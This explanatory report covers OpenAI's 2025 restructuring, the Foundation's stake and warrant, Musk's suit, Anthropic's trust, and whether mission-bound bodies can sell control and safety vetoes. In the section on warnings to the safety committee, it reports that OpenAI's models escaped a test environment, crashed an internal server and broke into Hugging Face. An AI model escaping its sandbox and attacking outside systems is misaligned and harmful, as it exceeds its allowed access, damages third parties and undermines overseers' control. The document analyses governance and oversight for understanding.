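On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said its board decided this after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ten days later, its lawyers told California's attorney general that the restructuring involved no change of control, so the $97.4 billion bid had "no relevance" to whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price.

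The deal closed on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, implying a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contract that lets its holder acquire shares later at a price set in advance. It expires after 15 years and gives the Foundation shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold by then, or about 16.6 percent a year. The further the price ends above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers.

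| Right | Before the deal | After the deal | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profits | Capped stake, reportedly about 2% | 26% of the shares, with no cap | About $130 billion at closing |
| Very large profits | Everything above the caps | Its 26%, plus the warrant | $26.8 billion for the warrant at the end of 2025 |
| Control | Nonprofit managed the whole enterprise | Appoints the board, approves listed decisions and can halt releases | None |

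The nonprofit therefore exchanged its old option for shares and a new option. The old option had no expiry date that OpenAI has disclosed and would have paid every dollar above the caps. The new one pays on a single date, and the number of shares it covers is unknown.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favor speed when caution would be better for the public. Its statement describes the target as a tenfold rise within 15 years, whereas OpenAI says the warrant depends on the price at expiry, so a brief surge in 2030 would earn the Foundation nothing. But the warrant does reward risk, which is awkward because the Foundation has the power to halt releases. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to multiply the share price by five, while a reckless one has a 25 percent chance of multiplying it by 20 and a 75 percent chance of bankrupting the company. The Foundation's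 shares have the same expected value under both plans, but the warrant can pay out only under the reckless one.

### The control that the nonprofit did give up

The Foundation's control after the deal was narrower than the nonprofit's had been. OpenAI had told investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Now the mission has that priority only on safety and security. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, but the new terms give Microsoft access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, through 2032.

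OpenAI's new charter also settles a point that the memorandum with California left open. Other stockholders can remove directors of the business by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted all its shares against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for it, based on the stakes held when the deal closed, which would be impossible without Microsoft.

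Nobody has published a separate price for any of these changes. Some of the $130 billion may therefore be payment for control the Foundation lost, even though it kept its power to appoint the board.

### What the bid implied about control

The October terms offer one rough way to divide up Musk's bid. By the end of 2025 the Foundation's warrant was worth about 19 percent as much as its shares, according to figures in OpenAI's tax filing. The shares and warrant together were therefore worth about 31 percent of the company (0.26 × 1.19). If that was a fair exchange for the nonprofit's profit claims, and the claims were worth the same fraction of the company in February 2025, then

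control = $97.4 billion − 0.31 × value of the company

| Value of OpenAI in February 2025 | Profit claims at 31% | Left for control |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024 round) | $49 billion | $49 billion |
| $340 billion (reported price of the next round) | $105 billion | −$8 billion |

The implied price of control ranges from half the bid to below zero, depending on which valuation the bidders believed. The calculation also assumes that the October exchange was fair, which the critics dispute. If the nonprofit's profit claims were worth half the company, the amount left for control would be $19 billion at the lower valuation and −$73 billion at the higher one.

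A negative figure would suggest that the bidders had offered less than the profit claims were worth, as they might if they wanted a bargain or expected a refusal. It wouldn't mean that control was a burden.

### How the attorneys general judged fairness

A fair price was hard to establish because the nonprofit had no independent buyer to negotiate with. When the deal closed, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter also sat on the board of the business. OpenAI says independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's board and the directors approved the terms unanimously, but it doesn't name the advisers. The attorneys general came closest to acting as a separate negotiator for the nonprofit.

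In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company. One of her three stated aims was for the nonprofit to be "treated fairly", both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A year later, she announced that she would not object. The announcement lists commitments on safety and control but doesn't include a valuation or Moelis's conclusions.

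California relied on OpenAI's word about the price as well as the structure. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI represented that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The document mentions advisers to the attorney general but doesn't name them. It also reserves all the state's rights, so the state could revisit the price if OpenAI had left out something important.

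The two reviews are evidence that the price was not absurd, and they probably helped raise it from the reported $30 billion. Delaware's professional adviser had access to figures that the public has never seen. But neither office has explained how it valued the profits above the caps, which readers would most need to know to check the result. Neither office published a value for control either. If the nonprofit was keeping control, the regulators could judge whether it was treated fairly by looking at profits, and protect its control through conditions.

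### Was the charity underpaid?

Not For Private Gain accepts that 26 percent was much better than the stake under discussion in January 2025. In its statement, the group calls the outcome a loss for the public unless the shares and warrant together match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. It thinks a match is unlikely but can't calculate the shortfall without knowing the caps and the warrant's terms.

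According to Transformer, Mowshowitz argues that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than 50 percent of the company. At the October valuation, that share would be worth more than $250 billion, at least $120 billion more than the nonprofit's 26 percent stake. The warrant would cover part of the gap, but at its year-end value of $26.8 billion, the shortfall would still be more than $90 billion. He reasons that the nonprofit owned most of the value in the outcomes where AGI makes OpenAI worth trillions, and should not have sold that value so cheaply.

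OpenAI has answered mainly by describing what the Foundation received. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that $130 billion made the Foundation one of the best-resourced charities ever and that its stake would grow with the company. OpenAI also says the shares and warrant could make the Foundation the largest single beneficiary of the company's success in the long run. In the May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets to private use, arguing that the nonprofit still held its profit claims and would exchange them for a substantial stake. OpenAI has not published an estimate of what those claims were worth.

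The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and finished it with $167 billion in assets. The increase overstates its gain from the deal because the $14 million excludes the value of the claim on future profits that it already held.

A better argument in OpenAI's favor is that the nonprofit's old claim might have lost much of its value if the company couldn't raise money. In the earlier example, with caps of $1 trillion, the claim was worth $200 billion because OpenAI had a 5 percent chance of earning $5 trillion. A 26 percent stake in the same company would be worth only $127 billion. But if the chance would have fallen to 2 percent without the restructuring, the old claim would have been worth $80 billion, and the nonprofit would have gained by exchanging it.

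So the dispute depends on how high the caps were and how badly OpenAI needed to remove them. Outsiders can judge only the second, and only partly. Investors had made funding conditional on changes to the structure, which supports OpenAI's side, but they also wanted the caps gone for their own benefit. A nonprofit that could refuse to remove the caps was in a strong position to demand more than compensation for its loss, such as a share of everything the investors stood to gain.

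The size of insiders' stakes has sharpened the criticism. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). One executive's shares were worth as much as the whole stake reportedly on offer to the charity sixteen months earlier. But OpenAI's valuation had risen several times over by then, so the comparison doesn't show what either should have received.

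### Why the trial did not settle the price

Musk's suit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he sought up to $134 billion in damages, while Hairsine puts the demand at about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, payable to an OpenAI nonprofit. Musk also wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman told the jury he hoped that as OpenAI did well, "the nonprofit will do even better".

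In May the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. Because she dismissed them as late, she did not have to decide whether the charity had received too little or what its old rights had been worth.

A win for Musk might not have produced a price for control either. Undoing the restructuring would have restored the Foundation's old claims without anyone having to value them. Damages would have been a payment for wrongdoing, and the Foundation would have partly funded them through its 26 percent stake, which would have lost about 26 cents in value for every dollar OpenAI paid the Foundation.

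### What the stake is worth now

The Foundation's 2025 tax filing gives the first published value of the warrant. The filing showed that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of the year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are almost certainly the warrant, since 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, describes the assets as equity and warrants.

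OpenAI has since raised money at much higher valuations. In November 2026 it raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

| Date | Value of OpenAI | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $130 billion |
| May 2026 | $852 billion | $222 billion |
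| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $325 billion |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are upper limits unless the Foundation has acquired more shares, because OpenAI issues new stock when it raises money. If new investors received 10 percent of the company after the restructuring, the Foundation's 26 percent would have shrunk to 23.4 percent, worth about $293 billion in November.

The warrant has probably gained proportionally more than the shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's share price was at most two and a half times its October 2025 level. It would now have to grow by 10 or 11 percent a year to reach ten times that level by 2040, compared with 16.6 percent at the start.

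Most of this wealth is unrealized. Altman said in 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*, so the Foundation can't yet sell shares on an exchange. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its year-end assets, and approved about $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December 2026. A mission-bound holder that trades its rights for shares may wait years before the money protects anyone.

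The later funding rounds also show that investors would buy OpenAI shares while the Foundation appointed the board. The profit caps had probably deterred them more than the nonprofit's control had. But the rise in valuation from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion doesn't measure what that control costs them, because nobody knows what they would have paid if shareholders chose the directors.

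## Can a mission-bound body sell its control rights, and who must agree?

The OpenAI Foundation kept control in the 2025 restructuring, but its board can decide to give that control up by relinquishing the Class N stock, under the foundation's memorandum with the California Attorney General. Anthropic's trust has less freedom, since the charter in force just before the listing required other stockholders to agree before the trust could convert its Class T share into ordinary stock. Both holders also owe duties that could rule out a sale even if their documents allow it.

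### What California gets from 21 days' notice

The Foundation must notify California's attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the business
- a change to the mission in the business's charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens Class N in some other way
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

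The notice must include every fact the attorney general needs to evaluate the change, and the 21-day period doesn't start until the notice is complete. The attorney general can ask for more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives the office no power to refuse the change. If the 21 days pass and no court has intervened, the Foundation can consent.

The list doesn't mention giving up Class N. Selling it to a single buyer would clearly be a change of control. If the Foundation returned the stock to the company, and thousands of stockholders began electing the board, its lawyers could argue that nobody new had taken control. The attorney general could reply that the Foundation had controlled the business and no longer did. That seems the better reading, but the clause should have settled the point.

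The safety veto has weaker protection. The Foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. The Foundation must also "promptly" send the attorney general any material amendment to the contract that provides the committee's approval right, but "promptly" could mean after the amendment is signed. A buyer who wanted only to end the safety veto might therefore face a lighter process than one who wanted to move OpenAI's headquarters to Texas.

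Notice is still useful because the attorney general can sue. The memorandum reserves all the state's rights, so the state can object to a later sale even though it didn't object in 2025. Under charity law, the attorney general could ask a court to block a sale that betrayed the Foundation's purpose, to recover money the charity had lost, or to remove directors who had breached their duties. Delaware's attorney general could bring a similar case. Either would have to persuade a judge, and a judge might hesitate to overrule directors who had taken professional advice.

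OpenAI could also ask for easier terms, since the parties can end the memorandum if both consent in writing. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure was making it hard to list at a reasonable valuation.

Most of the Foundation directors voting on a sale would probably also be directors of the business. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter and Christiano could negotiate a sale as a separate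 committee, as independent directors often do when their colleagues have a conflict of interest.

### What happened to Anthropic's stockholder override

In 2023 Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, described three ways to change its powers.

| Who had to agree in 2023 | What has changed since |
|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote |
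| The trustees and the directors, until the trustees could elect a majority of the board | This route should have closed in February 2026, when the trust gained the right to fill a fourth seat |
| A supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees | It was missing from the charter in force just before the listing |

The lawyers called the stockholders' power to act alone a "failsafe", and the supermajority required to use it was to grow over time. An essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, treated this failsafe as a reason to doubt that the trust had much power.

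According to loops, the charter no longer contained the override by October 2026. It did allow Class T to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several share classes. loops presumed that the trust agreement still let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust. That would depart from the 2023 design, in which the charter and the trust agreement were supposed to use the same amendment rules.

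Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements with its registration statement later that month. The filed trust agreement is a better authority than anything written in 2023. Stokel-Walker says that changing the structure after the listing would be very difficult and would need substantial agreement from several parties, which suggests that no one group can do it alone.

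If a supermajority override did survive, the founders' share may have changed whom it serves. Suppose stockholders could still end the trust's powers with a fraction s of the general vote. With the founders in favour, the fraction of Class A votes they would also need is

x = (s − 0.501) / 0.499

| Supermajority required | Class A votes needed if the founders agree | Class A votes needed if the founders object |
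|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% | Impossible |
| 75% | 50% | Impossible |
| 85% | 70% | Impossible |

The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares together, so they would need less support from the public than the table implies. Rijo adds that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities. In June 2026 Fried called the override a "kill switch" that investors could use against the trustees. If the override is now decided by the general vote, investors can't use it unless the founders agree. A rule that counted each class separately would give investors more say.

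According to KSL, Anthropic's filing also covers what happens if the trust loses control, either because Class T disappears or because someone who isn't bound by the company's mission acquires it. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions only require them to balance the mission against other interests, and a buyer who chose four of the seven directors could choose people who would strike that balance in the buyer's favour.

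Enough parties acting together can end the trust's powers, but the trust agreement determines whether stockholders can still do so against the trustees' will.

### Could someone pay the trustees to agree?

If a change needs the trustees' consent, a buyer might offer to pay for that consent. Converting the single Class T share into a single ordinary share would give the trust stock worth only $83 at the offer price, so any serious payment would have to come from a separate deal.

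Trust law forbids trustees to profit from their office without permission, so a court could make them hand over such a payment. Kevin Frazier, a law and AI scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A private offer to one of them, such as a well-paid job a year later, would be harder to detect than a payment.

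A payment to the trust itself would become trust property, which the trustees could use only for the trust's purpose of making Anthropic balance profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. If the trust sold its Class T stock for $10 billion, it would no longer have any power over Anthropic, and it is hard to see how it could achieve that purpose by making grants. A judge could reasonably conclude that the sale had defeated the trust's purpose.

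The OpenAI Foundation's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broader than that of Anthropic's trust, and the Foundation can serve it by making grants. The Foundation therefore has a better legal argument than the trust for selling its control rights, even though it has more control to lose.

It is also unclear who would challenge a sale by Anthropic's trust. The trust relies on a Delaware statute for noncharitable purpose trusts, so an attorney general's power over charities may not cover it. The company and its long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust's terms, but they are also the most likely buyers. If they paid the trust to give up Class T, they would have no reason to sue.

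### The duties of a charity that sells

A charity's directors must believe that a sale will advance its purpose, which is a stricter test than whether it will bring in money. Under the California memorandum, the OpenAI Foundation's directors must likewise further the mission and act with loyalty and care.

The charity's directors must also get fair value for its control rights, regardless of the value recorded in its accounts. Directors who accepted the first offer, or relied on an adviser paid only if the deal closed, would struggle to show that they had been careful.

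Finally, the value of the control right must not go to insiders. Suppose a public charity sold a control right worth $15 billion to one of its leaders for $10 billion. Under American tax law, the leader would have to repay the $5 billion difference and pay a tax that starts at 25 percent of it, or $1.25 billion. Indirect gains are harder to catch. An executive who owned $30 billion of the company's stock, about what Greg Brockman held in OpenAI, would gain $300 million without buying anything from the charity if ending a safety veto raised the share price by 1 percent.

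### The chocolate company that Pennsylvania kept

The trust behind the Milton Hershey School, a Pennsylvania boarding school for children from poor families, tried to sell the Hershey chocolate company in 2002. The trust held about 77 percent of the votes and a little under a third of the equity. More than half its wealth was in Hershey, so the trustees had an ordinary financial reason to diversify. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company.

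Residents of Hershey feared that a new owner would close factories, and they protested along with former pupils. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court. A judge temporarily blocked the sale in early September, about six weeks after the plan became public, and a higher court upheld the order. The trustees then voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. The state later passed a law requiring trustees in this position to consider the effect on the local community.

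Fisher had no veto. He won by persuading a judge that a completed sale would be almost impossible to undo, and the same argument would be strong against selling a safety power. But six weeks is twice the notice California's attorney general would get from OpenAI, and the harm to Hershey's workers was much easier to explain to a judge than the risk from a future AI model.

The law scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, including roughly $850 million that belonged to the school's trust. They argued that Fisher had harmed the children the trust existed to help. Pennsylvania's courts had allowed him to speak for the town as well as the school, though their interests differed. A safety body might have the opposite problem if a sale improved its own finances but left everyone else less safe.

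### An insurer that failed to win approval

CareFirst was the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland and the Washington area. In 2001 it agreed to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint, a larger insurer, for a price that eventually reached $1.37 billion. The money would have gone to public purposes, since a nonprofit has no owners to receive it.

Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the proposed sale of CareFirst in March 2003. He found that its directors had not done enough to establish that the price was fair or that the sale served the public, and he objected to the large bonuses executives would receive. The case therefore involved all three of a charity's duties: to serve its purpose, to get a fair price and to prevent private gain.

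Larsen had two advantages over California's attorney general. CareFirst had to persuade him to approve its sale, whereas the attorney general would have to persuade a court to stop OpenAI. Larsen also spent more than a year on his review. His task was comparatively easy too, because his advisers could look at the prices of other Blue Cross insurers that had converted and been sold, while nobody has ever sold a veto over the release of AI models.

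### The case for selling

The argument for selling a safety right has three steps:

1. Somebody would pay a high price for the right.
2. The money would reduce more risk if the holder spent it on something else.
3. Selling the right would therefore serve the holder's mission.

This argument has some merit, because a veto at one company doesn't stop its rivals from releasing equally dangerous models, while research on how to test or secure AI systems could make all of them safer. A holder that waits might also lose its power without compensation. Unilever overrode a decision on Israel by Ben & Jerry's independent directors, and Gioino notes that Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses. Directors who expect to lose a similar dispute might do more good by settling early, although a buyer who expects to win won't offer much.

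### Would the price mean anything?

A buyer's offer shows that a right has a price, but not that the price is fair. The usual ways of checking fairness work badly here. Founders who were paid for their extra votes could keep the money, so those payments are weak evidence of what a safety body should accept.

An auction would set a market price for control, but a charity's duty to get full value could push it to sell to the highest bidder even when its purpose should rule that buyer out. Its directors can properly accept a lower offer from a buyer who will protect the mission, as long as they can explain how much they gave up and why.

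The seller also relies on the buyer for most of its information. Whether a veto is worth keeping depends on how dangerous the blocked releases would be, and the company has the best evidence of that. Stokel-Walker reports that an internal group at OpenAI assesses the risks of its models, and that the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether they are safe enough to release, although the Foundation's committee can still intervene. Under the arrangement Morley and colleagues describe, Anthropic's trustees could request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company could withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

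Even a small bias in the risk estimate matters. In the earlier veto calculation, cutting the estimated chance of disaster per blocked release from 1 percent to 0.5 percent halved the trust's lowest acceptable price, from $10 billion to $5 billion. A company that wanted to buy the veto could get that discount without lying, by presenting its more reassuring test results first.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

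For now, the OpenAI Foundation's giving is limited more by how quickly it can find good projects and turn its shares into cash than by a lack of wealth. At its recent pace of about $1 billion in grants every eight months, it would take almost seven years to give away another $10 billion, and it would first have to spend the wealth it already has.

Anthropic's trust has no comparable fortune, so $10 billion would greatly increase what it could afford. But the trust was set up to choose directors. Its four trustees would have to build a large grantmaking organization from scratch, and the trust's purpose may not allow that.

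Some of what a veto does is also hard to replace with money. The seller could pay outsiders for more safety testing, but that wouldn't make the company act on the results. The seller could also lobby for a law letting a regulator stop dangerous releases, but it would then be spending the proceeds to recreate the power it had just sold, and the lobbying might fail.

### Would selling serve the mission?

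Even if both earlier steps hold, a permanent sale gives up the chance to learn more before deciding. Suppose Lantern's trust thinks its veto is equally likely to be worth $1 billion or $15 billion to the public, depending on how dangerous future models are, and expects to know which within a year. The average is $8 billion, so a $9 billion offer looks attractive.

If the offer stays open, the trust does better by waiting. It can take the $9 billion if the models prove fairly safe and keep a veto worth $15 billion if they don't, which is worth

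0.5 × $9 billion + 0.5 × $15 billion = $12 billion

If the offer has probability ρ of still being open in a year, waiting is worth $8 billion + ρ × $4 billion, ignoring the cost of delay. That exceeds $9 billion when ρ is above 25 percent. The trust should therefore turn down an offer that beats its own best estimate unless the buyer is likely to withdraw permanently. Once it has sold, the trust can't count on buying the veto back, because the news that makes the veto valuable to the public also makes it valuable to anyone who can charge for its use.

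The people who would bear the risk have no part in the negotiations. If losing the veto caused $20 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over a billion people, each would lose $20. That is too little for any of them to hire a lawyer, and they have no practical way to pool their money and outbid the shareholders. State attorneys general can represent some of them, but Californians elect California's attorney general, and people in Kenya or Indonesia have no representative. Outsiders would also struggle to judge a deal because, as Aprill points out, the law doesn't require these companies to publish much about how they are governed.

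These objections mean that a mission-bound body needs a strong justification for selling its control rights, though they don't prove that it should never sell. They are much stronger against selling power over dangerous releases than a say in ordinary business decisions.

### What a defensible buyout would need

A successor should hold the safety powers before the buyer pays anything. It would need its own staff and budget, direct access to the company's models and test results, and members whom the buyer can't choose or remove. Someone with no stake in the company, such as a state attorney general, should be able to go to court if the successor stops doing its job.

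OpenAI could arrange this more easily than Anthropic, because the Foundation could keep the safety veto and act as the successor itself. The contract behind the veto would have to define safety issues in much more detail, so that hostile directors couldn't argue that the veto didn't apply. Anthropic would have to create a product veto first, since its trust has none to pass on.

Taking the safety powers out of the sale would also test the buyer's motives. Suppose a bidder offers $12 billion for all the rights but only $2 billion if an independent successor holds the veto. The bidder was offering the other $10 billion for the freedom to release models that the successor might stop.

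The people who approve the deal should have no stake in the company and no seat on its board, and should choose their own advisers. Those advisers need to include both bankers and outside experts who can test the models directly. The seller should then publish the terms and ask a court to approve them in advance. Three weeks is too short for this process. The CareFirst review, which took more than a year, is a more realistic guide.

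A sale doesn't have to be permanent either. On the earlier figures, Lantern's shareholders should be willing to pay up to $3.8 billion to suspend the veto for five years. The trust would then get the veto back and could reconsider with better evidence. But if it came to rely on the payments, it would have a strong reason to renew the suspension however dangerous the models had become. The agreement should therefore restore the veto automatically after a serious safety failure and let the trust keep the money.

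## How can safety authority shrink without a sale?

A trust or foundation can keep every right attached to its stock and still lose influence over what the company does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate can propose one. Some projects are disastrous, so nobody wants to choose blindly. The superior learns enough to choose well with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks its own favourite. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because it expects the proposal to be better than nothing. The share of decisions that each one really makes is

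superior = E

subordinate = (1 − E) × e

Suppose a safety committee understands 20 percent of the decisions it has to approve, while managers understand 90 percent. In practice, the committee decides the 20 percent it understands, and the managers decide 90 percent of the rest, or 72 percent of the total. If more staff let the committee understand half the decisions, the managers' share falls to 45 percent, although the committee's legal powers have not changed.

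Aghion and Tirole explain that subordinates also gain real authority when their superiors have too much to do, when a decision is urgent, and when they report to several people. One benefit is that subordinates who expect to get their way show more initiative. But a body that exists to prevent disasters can refuse to approve what it doesn't understand. If it blocks every release until it has seen the evidence, managers have a reason to provide it.

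### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. A majority of the board could add or remove directors, and the board was "answerable only to itself", according to *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from that month. Voting together, the four had all the power that a voting index can measure.

Within five days, the directors had agreed to take Altman back. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Gioino recounts, and one of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, had joined them in calling for Altman's return. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

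The directors controlled who ran the company, but they couldn't make anyone work there. The staff could have left and built the same models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no power over appointments. If the directors had refused to back down, the nonprofit might therefore have lost all its influence over the technology.

Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman, was still a director in June 2026, so Fried went too far in telling Gioino that "all the board members who cared about safety are gone". The 2023 board gave employees little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. A board that prepared its case and had a successor ready might have kept more of the staff, so the crisis doesn't prove that no board could dismiss a popular chief executive.

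Smaller interventions have gone better. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Its requests for more information had delayed others, and he said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. A short delay harms employees and investors much less than losing a chief executive, so they have less reason to resist it. These delays therefore don't show that the committee could stop a major product for a year.

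### Nine directors on both boards

In June 2026, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the business's board. The next month, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who is only a non-voting observer at the business.

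Unless someone else has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the business's board. That makes nine directors on both boards, up from seven earlier in 2026. The restructuring terms gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had said an existing director would give up a seat on the business's board, but it met the deadline by adding Christiano instead.

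OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. The model partly supports this defence, because directors who attend the business's meetings learn more about it, which raises E. But they also approve its budgets and strategy, and may find it hard to stop a product they have already endorsed. Kolter and Christiano get much of the same information as observers, without a vote on the business's plans.

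The directors' own businesses can add to the conflict. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, but the compliance chief of OpenAI's business helps deliver it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

Christiano seems unlikely to be a passive member of the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15 percent within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He and Kolter could still lose a vote of the full Foundation board by nine to two.

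### Warnings the committee may not have heard

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together what happened inside the company before and after the attack:

- On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the test but advised that stopping it was not required.
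- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has not said whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warnings. The committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in testing. Its contractual right to approve safety-related actions might cover such a test, but the committee can use that right only if it knows about the test.

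The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the business "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation's board can require the business to supply the staff the board reasonably needs, so the Foundation is partly responsible if the committee lacks staff.

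Changes to internal rules could also weaken oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous models, covers models that the company uses internally as well as those it releases. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European law. It applies mostly to models used outside the company and requires less of OpenAI on outside testing. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that OpenAI will take it less seriously because only breaches of the newer policy carry penalties under California law.

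A looser policy doesn't reduce the committee's formal authority, but it may reduce the number of problems that reach the committee. OpenAI did respond to the attack by giving the committee oversight of the investigation, promising new safeguards and slowing some training.

### Trading away the AGI clause

OpenAI's board once had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence that did not cover AGI, so the board could have kept the company's most powerful systems from Microsoft by declaring that OpenAI had reached it.

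OpenAI gave up most of this power in two agreements with Microsoft.

| Terms | Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, but independent experts must verify it | Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, but OpenAI stops sharing revenue |
| April 2026 | The decision matters much less | OpenAI shares revenue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a cap |

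OpenAI got commercial benefits in return. The 2026 terms capped OpenAI's payments, made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. Neither company published a price for the AGI clause, so outsiders can't tell how much of the benefit was compensation for losing it.

The old clause was seriously flawed because declaring AGI would have ended some of OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft, which gave the board a commercial reason to declare AGI too early. Outside experts reduce that risk, but OpenAI could have accepted them and still kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence.

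Clauses like this are easy to trade away because they are in commercial contracts, while regulators and investors focus on stock and board seats. None of the six decisions that need the Foundation's written approval clearly covers an ordinary licence. OpenAI's business could therefore weaken a safety power in a deal with a customer or supplier without changing the Foundation's Class N stock.

### The founders and the fourth seat

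Before the listing, the trust at Anthropic competed for influence with more than one group. loops describes a board on which the trust elected four directors, common stockholders elected two, and preferred stockholders elected one. Since the listing, the founders' share has decided all three other seats in the general vote.

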